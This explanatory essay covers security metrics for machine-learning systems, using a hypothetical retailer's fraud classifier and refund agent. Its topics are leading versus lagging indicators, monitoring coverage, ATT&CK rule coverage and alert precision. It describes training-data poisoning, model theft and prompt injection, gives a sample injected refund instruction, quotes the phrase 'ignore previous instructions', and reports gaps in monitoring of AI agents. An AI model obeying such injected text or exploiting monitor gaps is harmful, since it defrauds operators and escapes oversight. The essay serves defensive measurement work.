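# Leading and Lagging Indicators of Security for Systems with Machine Learning Components

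## What is measured, and what makes an indicator leading or lagging

Organisations that depend on computer systems measure how secure those systems are. Some measures record damage, such as the number of successful attacks last quarter, the number of customer records leaked, and the total cost. Others describe protective work, such as the share of machines being monitored or the number of days engineers take to fix a known flaw. Security managers call the damage measures lagging indicators because the harm has already happened by the time it is measured. They call the measures of protective work leading indicators because they hope these will change before the damage measures do.

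That hope is not always justified, and the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is less clear than it looks. Machine learning adds further difficulties. An AI-embedded system is a product or service in which at least one component is a trained machine learning model, meaning software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An attacker can make such a component fail without breaking into anything, and many of the usual security metrics are counts of break-ins, so they would miss this kind of attack.

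### A retailer with two models

A hypothetical online retailer runs two machine learning components. One is a fraud classifier that scores about 500,000 orders a month from 0 to 1 for how likely each is to be fraudulent. A person reviews any order above a threshold before it ships. Once a month the retailer retrains the classifier on past orders, labelled by whether the cardholder later disputed the payment. The other component is a customer-service agent that runs on a language model rented from a supplier. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can refund up to $100 without human approval.

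The retailer's security program consists of the people, controls and routines that prevent, detect and respond to attacks on its systems. For the classifier, the program restricts who can write to the training data store, and engineers compare each retrained version with the last one before it goes live. For the agent, the program caps refunds, logs every conversation, and runs a rule check, separate from the language model, to confirm that the order exists and has not already been refunded. An on-call engineer can switch off the agent's permission to pay. The program also covers passwords, software patches and staff laptops, as any company's would.

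Machine learning adds four kinds of attack to the ordinary ones. In the first, an attacker designs a deceptive input that the model will get wrong. For example, a fraud ring lets new accounts age and keeps each order small until its orders score like anyone else's. In the second, attackers poison the training data by adding records that teach the next version of the model something false. The ring might make legitimate payments for hundreds of odd-looking small orders so that the model learns to treat the pattern as safe. The third is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions contained in text it is only supposed to process, such as a line in a return request telling the agent to pay a refund. The fourth is model theft, in which an attacker copies a model by taking the file or by sending many queries and training an imitation on the answers. A thief with a copy of the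 fraud classifier can test deceptive orders on it in private.

Of these attacks, only stealing the model file requires a conventional break-in. A deceptive order or an injected instruction may leave no trace except a single wrong decision logged among many correct ones.

### What the terms meant in refineries

A leading indicator is a measure taken before harm occurs and meant to help judge how likely harm is. A lagging indicator is a measure of harm or failure that has already happened. Economists used these terms earlier, but the debate over what they mean for preventing harm took place in process safety, the discipline of keeping flammable and toxic substances inside their pipes and tanks.

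Much of that argument followed an accident at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. During the start-up of a unit, a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a disposal drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the top and exploded. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident and reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

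*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that the BP refinery's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, and that the whole workforce received a bonus in 2004 for the improvement in that rate. Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths. Spills and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP had these figures too but gave them little weight, and managers' bonus contracts covered injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety.

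After the explosion, a panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, examined BP's safety management. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions, and it recommended an integrated set of leading and lagging indicators (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The CSB asked the industry for something similar, and an April 2010 standard for refineries and petrochemical plants sorted such indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 were for nationwide public reporting, and tiers 3 and 4 were for use inside each plant.

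Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had by then published its own method in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which practitioners call HSG254. A company first lists what could go wrong, identifies the control that guards against each accident, and describes what success for that control would look like. It then sets a lagging indicator, which shows whether the control achieved that success, followed by one or more leading indicators, which show whether people are carrying out the tasks the control depends on. For a maintenance regime, the lagging indicator might be the number of safety-critical parts that fail through wear, and the leading indicator the percentage of such parts inspected on schedule. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance". A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not, is enough to count as a lagging event, since chance often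 decides whether a failed control leads to a minor upset or a catastrophe.

The method applies fairly easily to the retailer. For the rule check on refunds, success means that the agent pays no refund the customer is not owed. The lagging indicator is the number of undue refunds found in the monthly reconciliation of accounts, and a leading indicator is the share of refunds that went through the check. HSE also explains how to interpret a disagreement between the two. If the leading figures are poor and the lagging figure is good, the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the control that matters. If the leading figures are good and the lagging figure is poor, the control probably does not work. In security, the lagging figure may also be good because nobody has attacked yet or because nobody noticed an attack, which is less of a concern in a refinery.

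### Hopkins's objection

Hopkins found that neither document uses the labels consistently. The Baker panel at one point treats lagging indicators as measures of harm, but then gives as examples unexpected losses of containment and failures of critical alarms, which often harm nobody. It blames BP for relying on lagging indicators, yet the indicator it most wanted BP to adopt, a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, is also lagging. Hopkins argues that the problem with BP's injury rate was that it counted the wrong hazard, trips and falls instead of explosions, and not that it lagged. A retailer that sees fewer malware infections on staff laptops and infers that its fraud classifier is safe makes the same mistake, and using a leading indicator about laptops would not correct it.

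HSE's guide, by contrast, is inconsistent about which indicators are leading and which are lagging. Hopkins separates three things that a company can count: routine safety activity, failures that this activity uncovers, and failures in actual use. He shows that their classification differs under the guide's formal definition, most of its examples, and its remark that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging ones outcomes. His analysis applies as follows to tests in which the retailer's own staff try prompt injections on the agent.

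| What the retailer counts | Formal definition | Most examples | Input or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scheduled injection tests that staff ran on time | not covered | leading | leading |
| Share of those tests in which the agent wrongly paid | leading | leading | lagging |
| Refunds that real attackers obtained from the agent | lagging | lagging | lagging |

The middle row is the difficult one, and it is arguably the most informative of the three for a system that attackers have not yet targeted. A team can run every test on time and see the agent fail half of them, or fall behind schedule with an agent that would have passed.

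Hopkins concludes that the label matters little and asks instead whether enough countable events happen in the period to give a meaningful rate. If so, a company should count the failures themselves; otherwise, it should move upstream "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences". The answer also depends on what he calls zoom, because deaths may be frequent enough to track across an industry but far too rare at one site.

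The retailer faces both situations. Suppose cardholders dispute 0.2% of its orders, or 1,000 a month. If disputes were independent of one another, chance alone would move that figure by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000) in a typical month. Fraud comes in clusters, so the actual variation is larger, but a rise to 1,300 would still deserve attention. Suppose also that real attackers get money out of the agent by prompt injection about once a year. Even if the agent's security stays the same, the probability of a year with no such theft is e⁻¹, or 37%. Such a year is therefore almost no evidence of improvement, so for the agent the retailer has to look at test results or at something earlier in the chain of events that leads to theft.

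The criterion is somewhat weaker for security than for refineries. Hopkins ranks failures in use as the best indicator wherever they are frequent enough, but a poisoned classifier is easier to overlook than a refinery fire, so a security team can count only the failures it discovers. Attackers also study what defenders check and choose other targets, whereas corrosion does not respond to the inspection schedule.

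### Leading with respect to which event?

Naming the event that an indicator leads or lags clears up part of the confusion. Suppose an attacker gets write access to the retailer's training data on 1 March and an engineer discovers it on 11 March. The dwell time, which is the time between an intrusion and its discovery, is ten days. This is a lagging indicator of the intrusion. But if the next retraining is due on 15 March, no altered record has reached a live model by the time of the discovery, so the dwell time is a leading indicator of the fraud losses that the attacker was preparing. If the retraining happens on 5 March instead, a classifier trained on altered records will have been approving orders for six days by the time of the discovery, and the same ten-day dwell time will also lag the start of the losses.

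Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the event it is compared with, and the label can change with the retraining schedule. For an indicator to lead an event, its value must be available before the event, and the event's probability must differ with that value: P(event | high value) ≠ P(event | low value). Dates are enough to check the first condition, but checking the second requires data on what happened afterwards. People who call an indicator "leading" have often checked only the dates.

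Security metrics can also be classified by what they measure, regardless of timing. A process-health indicator measures whether people are doing the security work and whether it is working. An outcome measure records what attacks achieved. The time an engineer takes to contain an attack is a process-health indicator, even though it can't be measured until an attack has occurred.

Current US guidance has the same ambiguity. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-55, defines a leading indicator as a predictive metric that tracks events or behaviours preceding incidents, and a lagging indicator as a metric that tracks the outcome of events or trends. It also describes mean time to repair as predictive, although this can be calculated only after something has broken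 and been repaired. The metric can reasonably be called either leading or lagging, because past repair times lag the breakdowns they come from and help to forecast how long the next outage will last.

### NIST's four types of measure

Schroeder and colleagues begin their guide by limiting "measure" to quantities that keep their meaning outside the exercise that produced them. The share of authorised accounts that belong to current employees, say 98%, is a measure, while "Level 3" on a maturity scale and a red square on a risk chart are not, though both may be useful. The guide is not built on the distinction between leading and lagging indicators.

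They then sort measures into four types. Implementation measures record how far an organisation has put a control in place, usually as a percentage. For the retailer, that could be the share of its models whose training data go through an integrity check before each retraining. Effectiveness measures concern whether a control works, such as the share of test injections that the refund check stops. Efficiency measures concern timeliness, such as how long the on-call engineer takes to suspend the agent's refund permission after an attack is discovered. Impact measures express what security is worth to the organisation's mission, and the obvious one for the retailer is the money it loses each quarter to fraudulent refunds.

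The types in the list do not run in order from leading to lagging. Each measures something different about a control, and can do so before or after harm occurs. The share of test injections stopped is an effectiveness measure available before any loss, but Schroeder and colleagues' own example of effectiveness, the five-year trend in the percentage of incidents caused by improperly configured access controls, requires five years of incident data. Efficiency measures include both the days taken to patch a flaw that nobody has exploited and the hours taken to respond to someone who has exploited one. Impact measures include fines and the cost of incidents, but the guide's general example is the percentage of the organisation's budget that goes to security controls, which the organisation knows at the start of the year.

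Implementation measures come closest to being purely leading, because they normally record conditions that exist before an attack. But an investigator may also compute one after a breach, by counting how many of the breached machines lacked a patch. NIST's form for documenting a measure has a line for the measure's type but none for the event it is supposed to precede or follow, which seems to be a gap.

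The guide is firmer about relevance. An organisation that wants to keep a public website available could accurately count port scans (probes for open connections) per day, but the count would have no bearing on that goal. Measuring the percentage of the retailer's training records that are encrypted has a similar problem. The records' secrecy matters, but poisoning attacks their integrity, and an insider with legitimate access could alter them even if all of them were encrypted.

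### PCAST's case for looking ahead

*Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (February 2024), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), makes the most direct argument for preferring leading indicators. It is about critical infrastructure such as power grids, water works and pipelines, and covers machine learning only in a short appendix.

The council's complaint is that many companies go through hundreds of assessments, certifications and audits, and that too many of the resulting figures look backward. A record of past events does not necessarily prepare anyone for the next one. There are also so many figures that senior people treat few or none as important, and so cannot see where to put resources. PCAST proposes to replace hundreds of lagging indicators with tens of goals, and it offers ten candidates for a list of leading ones. Inventory completeness,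 the share of existing systems that the organisation knows about, is among them. Three others show the range:

- Hard-restart recovery time is the time needed to rebuild a system from scratch, as distinct from the usual targets for restoring a backup. For the retailer this would mean retraining the fraud classifier from verified order records, since a backup may contain the poisoned version.
- The control pressure index expresses how much of a critical objective rests on a single control. If an instruction to the language model is all that stands between an injected message and a payout, the pressure is as high as it can be. PCAST gives no formula.
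- The preventative maintenance level is the percentage of the cost of running systems that goes on upgrades, security patches and clearing up old technical compromises.

PCAST adds that every figure should include the date of its last assessment, especially after major changes to a system. This is particularly important for machine learning. The retailer replaces its classifier every month, so a test result from the spring describes a model it no longer runs.

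Half of the complaint concerns the number of indicators, but three hundred leading indicators would overwhelm a board just as easily. The other half rests on the council's belief that "if good practice is adopted then good outcomes will follow", and the council offers no data linking its ten candidates to fewer or shorter failures. Hopkins's criterion supports the case better than the council's own argument does. Catastrophic grid failures are so rare at any one operator that there is no rate to watch, so the operator has to monitor what precedes them. The retailer is in much the same position with its agent. For the fraud classifier, however, it has a monthly count of 1,000 disputed payments, and it would be worse off replacing that count with a maintenance percentage.

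The maintenance percentage also has a weakness unrelated to timing. Because it is a ratio, it rises if the retailer negotiates a cheaper hosting contract, even with no extra maintenance.

Both leading and lagging indicators can change for reasons other than security, so it is worth asking what else could have changed each one. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of phishing tests, in which an organisation sends fake fraudulent emails to its own staff. A badly designed test can produce a better score while giving less information about how staff would handle a well-designed phishing email. Similarly, the number of known vulnerabilities depends on how hard people have looked for them.

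Outcome measures can be just as misleading. The number of successful deceptive orders the retailer records is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the share of those successes that someone notices. With 400 attempts in a month, a 5% success rate and half of the successes noticed, the retailer records 10. Suppose it records 5 the next month. The retailer cannot tell from that count alone whether the classifier became twice as hard to fool, the fraud ring moved half its attempts to another shop, or the reviewer who used to spot these orders went on leave.

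## Monitoring coverage and the inventory behind it

Nobody can notice a deceptive order that left no record, so every count of attacks depends on how much of the business the security team can observe. Monitoring coverage is the share of systems, traffic or attack types that the team can observe, calculated as the number it monitors divided by the number that need monitoring. Companies usually know what they monitor, but deciding what needs monitoring takes judgement, and a company can report very different percentages for the same monitoring depending on what it includes.

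The retailer built its security program around the fraud classifier and the customer-service agent, but it has many other models. One ranks search results on the website, another screens job applications, and the marketing team signed up for a meeting transcriber without telling anyone. Suppose 80 of the retailer's systems contain a model, and the security team knows of 50 and collects logs from 45. The team reports 90% coverage (45/50), but true coverage is 56% (45/80).

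Inventory completeness, one of PCAST's candidate indicators, accounts for the whole gap. The retailer knows of 50 of its 80 systems, or 62.5%. As long as the retailer logs only systems it knows about,

true coverage = reported coverage × inventory completeness,

which gives 0.90 × 0.625 = 0.56. If the team starts logging the remaining five known systems, reported coverage goes to 100% and true coverage only to 62.5%. If it spends the time finding ten of the missing thirty and has not connected them yet, reported coverage drops to 45/60, or 75%, while true coverage stays where it was. A team that looks for unknown systems will therefore report worse coverage, for a while, than a team that does not look. A board that sees coverage without completeness can't tell this from a real decline.

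Few boards see how complete their company's asset inventory is, according to Ali Nouman, a security manager writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. Nouman argues that the usual dashboards assume a stable set of assets, while staff add to it unseen by adopting AI tools without approval, and suggests that boards ask what percentage of AI use is visible. The article gives no figures, so this is one practitioner's impression, but the question is still a good one because a company can partly answer it.

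### Estimating the systems nobody listed

A company can estimate how many systems are missing from its inventory by compiling a second list without consulting the inventory, then checking what share of that list the inventory already contains. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose the retailer's network engineers search a month of outgoing traffic and find 32 systems that exchange data with a model, of which 20 are among the 50 in the inventory. If the search was equally likely to find listed and unlisted systems, the inventory is about 20/32, or 62.5%, complete, and the total number of systems is about 50/0.625, or 80. In general, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ is the number of systems in the inventory, n₂ is the number found by the search, and m is the number in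 both.

Twenty matches is a small sample. The standard error is about 8 systems, so a 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 64 to 95, and completeness could be anywhere between 53% and 78%. But the two lists together contain 50 + 12 = 62 different systems, so whatever the real total is, true coverage cannot exceed 45/62, or 73%, and the reported 90% is wrong.

The assumption of equal chances is the weak point. If the team built its inventory from invoices, nearly every system in the purchasing records will already be there. If 24 out of 25 match, for example, the formula gives a completeness of 96% and a total of 52 systems. Two lists that miss the same systems make the inventory look more complete than it is, so the second list should come from a source that wasn't used to build the inventory.

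Each source has different gaps. Network traffic doesn't show a model that runs on a laptop, or one inside a supplier's product, because the supplier's servers call that model. Purchasing records omit free tools, as well as features that a supplier adds to software the retailer already pays for. A staff survey can cover all of these, but people who use an unapproved tool have a reason to deny it.

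A survey can use a coin toss to protect people who admit to using unapproved tools. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers yes on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. If 260 of 400 people (65%) answer yes, the share who use unapproved tools is about 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 30%, give or take 10 percentage points, and no single answer shows that someone uses one. Forty of these people may be using the same transcriber, so the survey is better as a warning that the inventory is incomplete than as an estimate of how many systems are missing from it.

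### Other denominators

Systems are only one thing to count. The retailer might truthfully report any of these figures for the same month:

| Denominator | What the retailer monitors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the inventory | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Systems that exist | 45 of 80 | 56% |
| Requests to models | 1.96 million of 2 million | 98% |
| Log sources the team has identified as useful | 12 of 20 | 60% |
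| Models the retailer trains itself, with a record of changes to their training data | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The share of requests is high because the retailer logs its busiest systems. It fairly describes what happens to ordinary customers, but attackers do not choose systems by traffic. A forgotten tool that can write to the training data store might handle only a few dozen requests a month, so leaving it out would hardly change the percentage. Attackers may even prefer such systems. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes espionage groups that target routers and similar network devices because these typically lack the monitoring software found on laptops and servers. If attacks fell evenly across the retailer's 80 systems, its monitoring could detect at most 56% of them, and the share is lower when attackers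 look for unmonitored systems.

The choice of log sources limits which kinds of attack can appear in the data. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to help investigators. Its search queries cover 16 of about 200 techniques in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The paper attributes this to the tool's inputs, which are recordings of network traffic and Windows event logs. Email gateway logs would add coverage of phishing, for example, and data from software on individual machines would add coverage of stored credential theft. The retailer has a similar gap wherever it lacks the access log of a training data store, because network data alone would not show who relabelled a batch of orders. The percentage of log sources monitored counts that access log the same as the office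 printers' log.

Coverage can also be measured as the share of stages in a model's life that are monitored. Attackers can interfere with a model during training, evaluation or deployment, but companies tend to monitor deployed models first because customers use them. When the evaluation group METR began reviewing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in July 2026, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model trains by earning rewards, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), an account of METR's October findings. In August, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all such runs on its more capable models, according to an earlier article, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

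Poisoning of the retailer's classifier would happen during training, and logs of live decisions would record only its effects. Evaluation is also easy to overlook, but an insider who can edit the test orders could make a poisoned version pass the monthly comparison with its predecessor. The retailer's logs would then include every order that version approved, but not the edits to the test orders.

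### What a log has to contain

Counting a system as logged does not settle whether the log is any use. A web server's log might record that the agent received a message at 14:02 and replied two seconds later without an error, which would be equally true of a successful prompt injection. To reconstruct an attack on a model, an investigator needs a good deal more:

- Inputs, meaning everything the model received. For the agent this includes order notes and attachments that it fetched itself, because the injected instruction may be in one of those.
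- Outputs, meaning the agent's replies, or for the classifier the score and the threshold in force at the time.
- Tool calls, which are the actions an agent takes in other systems. The record of a refund should include the amount, the order and the permission that allowed it.
- Versions of the model, its standing instructions (the prompt) and its settings. The supplier may update the rented model without much notice, and an engineer who reruns the suspicious message on a newer version may see it fail harmlessly.
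- Changes to training data: who added, altered or relabelled which records, when, and which versions of the model trained on them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) calls for much the same technical record and adds an organisational one, covering changes to a system's design, its documented safeguards and the approvals behind them. For example, if a manager raised the agent's refund limit from $100 to $500, the payment log would show larger refunds from then on, but only the record of the approval would explain why.

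A stricter coverage figure would count only systems whose logs contain every item that applies to them. If 16 of the retailer's 45 logged systems meet that standard, coverage for investigation is 16/80, or 20%.

Storage is unlikely to limit the retailer's logging, since 500,000 scored orders a month at 5 kilobytes each take up only 2.5 gigabytes. Privacy is a harder problem because customers type addresses, health details and card numbers into chat windows, which makes a complete log of the agent's inputs worth stealing. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging user data raises privacy concerns that pseudonyms may not remove, and that the company deploying a model may not have access to some of the context it worked from. The retailer could keep full conversations for a limited time and keep tool calls and version numbers, which contain far less about the customer, for longer. Once a conversation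 had been deleted, the retailer could still establish that an odd refund occurred in March, but it could no longer read the message that caused it.

People catch many incidents even when a system has good logs. In a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. People can also notice incidents in a system that has no monitoring. The retailer's cardholders will report fraudulent orders whether or not the retailer logs anything. But customers won't report refunds they were not owed, so the retailer has to rely on its own records for the agent's payments.

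### How far back the logs go

Coverage figures normally don't reflect how long logs are kept, so a system that deletes its logs overnight counts the same as one with two years of history. Retention matters when somebody discovers an attack and wants to know how it began. Kutscher describes intrusions with BRICKSTORM malware that went undiscovered for nearly 400 days, while standard policies keep logs for 90. Those logs would cover about 22.5% of such an intrusion and miss roughly the first 310 days, including the attacker's initial entry. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and copying those from network devices to central storage.

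Those were intrusions into networks, but short log retention is a bigger problem for a model that a company keeps retraining. In 400 days the retailer produces about 13 versions of its classifier. If an attacker could write to the training data throughout, any of the 13 might have learned from altered records, and 90 days of logs would show only the changes behind the last three. PCAST wants operators to know how long a rebuild from scratch would take. The retailer's engineers could not confidently start one, because they would not know how far back to go for clean data. The retailer should keep the record of changes for as long as it trains on the data the record describes. The record takes up little space because it is a list of edits.

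A 90-day retention policy can also be too short for ordinary fraud. Card networks commonly give cardholders around 120 days to dispute a payment, so some disputes arrive after the retailer has deleted the score and model version recorded for the order.

One remedy is for the retailer to report coverage at a specific age, such as the share of systems whose activity from 180 days ago its investigators can still read. If only 8 of the 45 logged systems keep records that long, coverage at 180 days is 8 of 80 systems, or 10%.

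### Coverage of attack techniques

Many security teams measure monitoring coverage by counting attack methods instead of systems, usually from the ATT&CK list. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing credentials, a technique is a general way of achieving it, and a procedure is a specific way somebody has carried out the technique. A team labels each detection rule with the technique it is meant to catch and reports the share of techniques that have at least one rule.

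*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the share of ATT&CK techniques covered by a product's rules is a sound measure of security. It compares the rules of three commercial detection products, as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in the catalogue. Carbon Black had rules for 55% of the techniques, Splunk for 52% and Elastic for 48%. Splunk and Elastic also give each rule a risk score, which helps analysts prioritize alerts. Counting only high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. A busy team's coverage in practice is probably closer to these lower figures.

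No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often for good reason. The known detection methods work poorly for 21 of them, in many cases because they would raise too many false alarms. Others happen where the products cannot observe them, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media pages. A vendor would have to add bad rules to reach 100% coverage.

The labels are also unreliable. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of the same Windows program but labeled them as different techniques. A company that owned both products could count two techniques as covered when it had nearly the same rule twice.

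Measured coverage depends as much on which techniques are counted as on which systems are. Virkud and colleagues also looked at Sigma, a free, volunteer-maintained collection of rules, and found that it covered 79% of all techniques. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) ranked techniques by their importance to hospitals and other health organisations, and found Sigma rules for only 12 of the 42 in its top tier, or 29%. The two studies used different editions of ATT&CK, so the comparison is rough. Still, a hospital that relied on the 79% figure would overestimate how well Sigma covers the techniques most important to it.

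A more basic problem is that one technique can cover many different actions. *MITRE ATT&CK* (2023), a survey of research on the catalogue, mentions one sub-technique with 55 recorded procedures. A rule that caught only one of them would count as covering the sub-technique while detecting about 2% of the recorded ways to do it. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found evidence of this problem in MITRE's own product tests, where the products' ability to observe the same technique differed greatly between rounds. It concluded that techniques are too coarse a unit for measuring detection. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) analysed 292 Sigma rules and found that 129 could miss variants of the behaviour they were written to catch. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) notes that rules of this kind also cannot identify variants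 that nobody has modelled yet.

Rules also change after somebody has labelled them. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traced these exclusions through nine years of changes to Sigma. The rules' own authors had assigned at least one technique label in 90.3% of the 2,355 rule histories studied. An exclusion does more damage when only one rule covers a technique than when a hundred do, because no other rule will detect the excluded activity. The narrowed rule keeps its label, so the coverage percentage does not change.

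MITRE maintains a separate catalogue of attacks on models, called ATLAS, which includes data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. The studies above concern ATT&CK, but most of their reasons for caution also apply to ATLAS. Some ATLAS techniques take place on the attacker's own computers. If a thief trains an imitation of the fraud classifier, for example, the retailer can log only the queries the thief sent beforehand. The problem of variants is probably worse than in ATT&CK, because an injected instruction can be worded in any way. If the retailer has a rule that matches the phrases used in last year's injections, it can mark prompt injection as covered even if the rule catches only one attempt in fifty.

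A more accurate entry for each technique would list the variants the team has tried and how many the monitoring detected. That takes more work than filling in a grid, and teams mostly face pressure to do the latter. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that the company's customers tended to read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

Coverage supports a firm conclusion about detection only when it is low. The retailer has no logs from 35 of its 80 systems, so its monitoring will miss every attack on those 35, however skilled its analysts are. If it logged all 80, it could detect attacks on any of them, but how often it did would depend on recall, the share of real attacks on monitored systems that raise an alert.

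## Alert quality and missed attacks

Recall means little without a measure of false alarms. The retailer could reach 100% recall by having its monitors raise an alert on every request, but nobody could investigate 2 million alerts a month. Two common measures of false alarms are the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, and precision, which is the share of alerts that correspond to real attacks. A monitor can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

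Suppose a system receives a million requests about every two weeks, one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor has 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Those million requests contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests. The monitor raises 70 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 70/10,069, or about 0.7%. At three minutes per alert, reviewing the roughly 720 alerts a day takes 36 hours of work and finds about five attacks.

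In general, if p is the share of events that are attacks, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The reason for the low figure is easier to see in odds:

odds that an alert is real = p/(1 − p) × r/f.

Here r/f is 70, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 70. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after an alert they are 70 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.7%.

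| Per million requests | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor above | 70 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Attacks become ten times as common | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, because all the false alerts remain. In the last row, precision rises about ninefold when attackers become more active, even though the monitor is no better than before. This matters to anyone who reports precision to a board.

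Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this arithmetic to computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that p is 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor with perfect recall has 66% precision, and one with 70% recall has 58%. At 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% at best. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions. The arithmetic holds for any attack rate and however staff respond to alerts, but the rate in this example was an assumption. The claim that staff would stop believing such alerts came from studies of power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run the experiment in security.

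Recall also covers only the monitored systems, which make up 56% of the retailer's systems. If attacks are spread evenly across all systems, the retailer detects about 39% of them (0.56 × 0.70). If only 30% of attacks hit monitored systems, it detects 21%.

### How rare attacks are

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, so precision measured on them overstates precision in real use. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated this effect for prompt-injection detectors. One detector's precision was 89.3% when 10% of inputs were attacks, and 7.0% when 0.1% were.

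Real rates can be much lower still. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and checked the 20,350 pages that matched. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million addresses. This is a minimum, since a phrase search cannot find injections that use other wording. The search's precision was only 48%, even though its false-positive rate was about 9 per million, close to Axelsson's 1 in 100,000. Many false matches were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. On the same 1.2 billion addresses, a detector with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.06%.

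*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening, over a thousand times the rate on web pages. Because attack rates differ this much between settings, the retailer cannot rely on a precision figure from another business.

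### What monitors of a model watch

An input classifier scores text before the main model reads it. For the agent, that text should include order notes and product names as well as customers' messages. An output filter scores the model's reply. Both raise an alert when the score passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold increases both recall and the false-positive rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a pair of such classifiers to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get prohibited information out of a model. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that detected the most test attacks within fixed limits on false positives.

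A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to screen every exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for jailbreaks and send suspicious ones to a slower classifier. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the slower classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate was only about 0.05%. The retailer can calculate an upper limit for its own monitors in the same way, without knowing which alerts were real. But it cannot attach a probe to a rented language model unless the supplier offers one.

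The usual remedy for low precision is to add a second check. If it cleared 99% of the 9,999 false alerts in the worked example and kept all 70 true ones, precision would rise to 41%. That gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first, and harmless text that looks like an attack may trigger both. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which is a reason to combine different kinds of monitor.

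Tool-call rules check the agent's actions. The retailer might raise an alert when the agent attempts a third refund to the same card in a week, or a refund on an order that the customer never mentioned. Such a rule works however the attacker words the injection, but it can respond only after the agent has tried to act. Legitimate work can also resemble an attack. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a trained monitor of agents' action sequences. Its 14 false alarms included an agent opening an unfamiliar website to collect its links and others running routine clean-up commands. The monitor gave 12 of the 14 a probability of attack above 99%, so raising the threshold modestly would not have removed them.

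### Why a drift alarm is ambiguous

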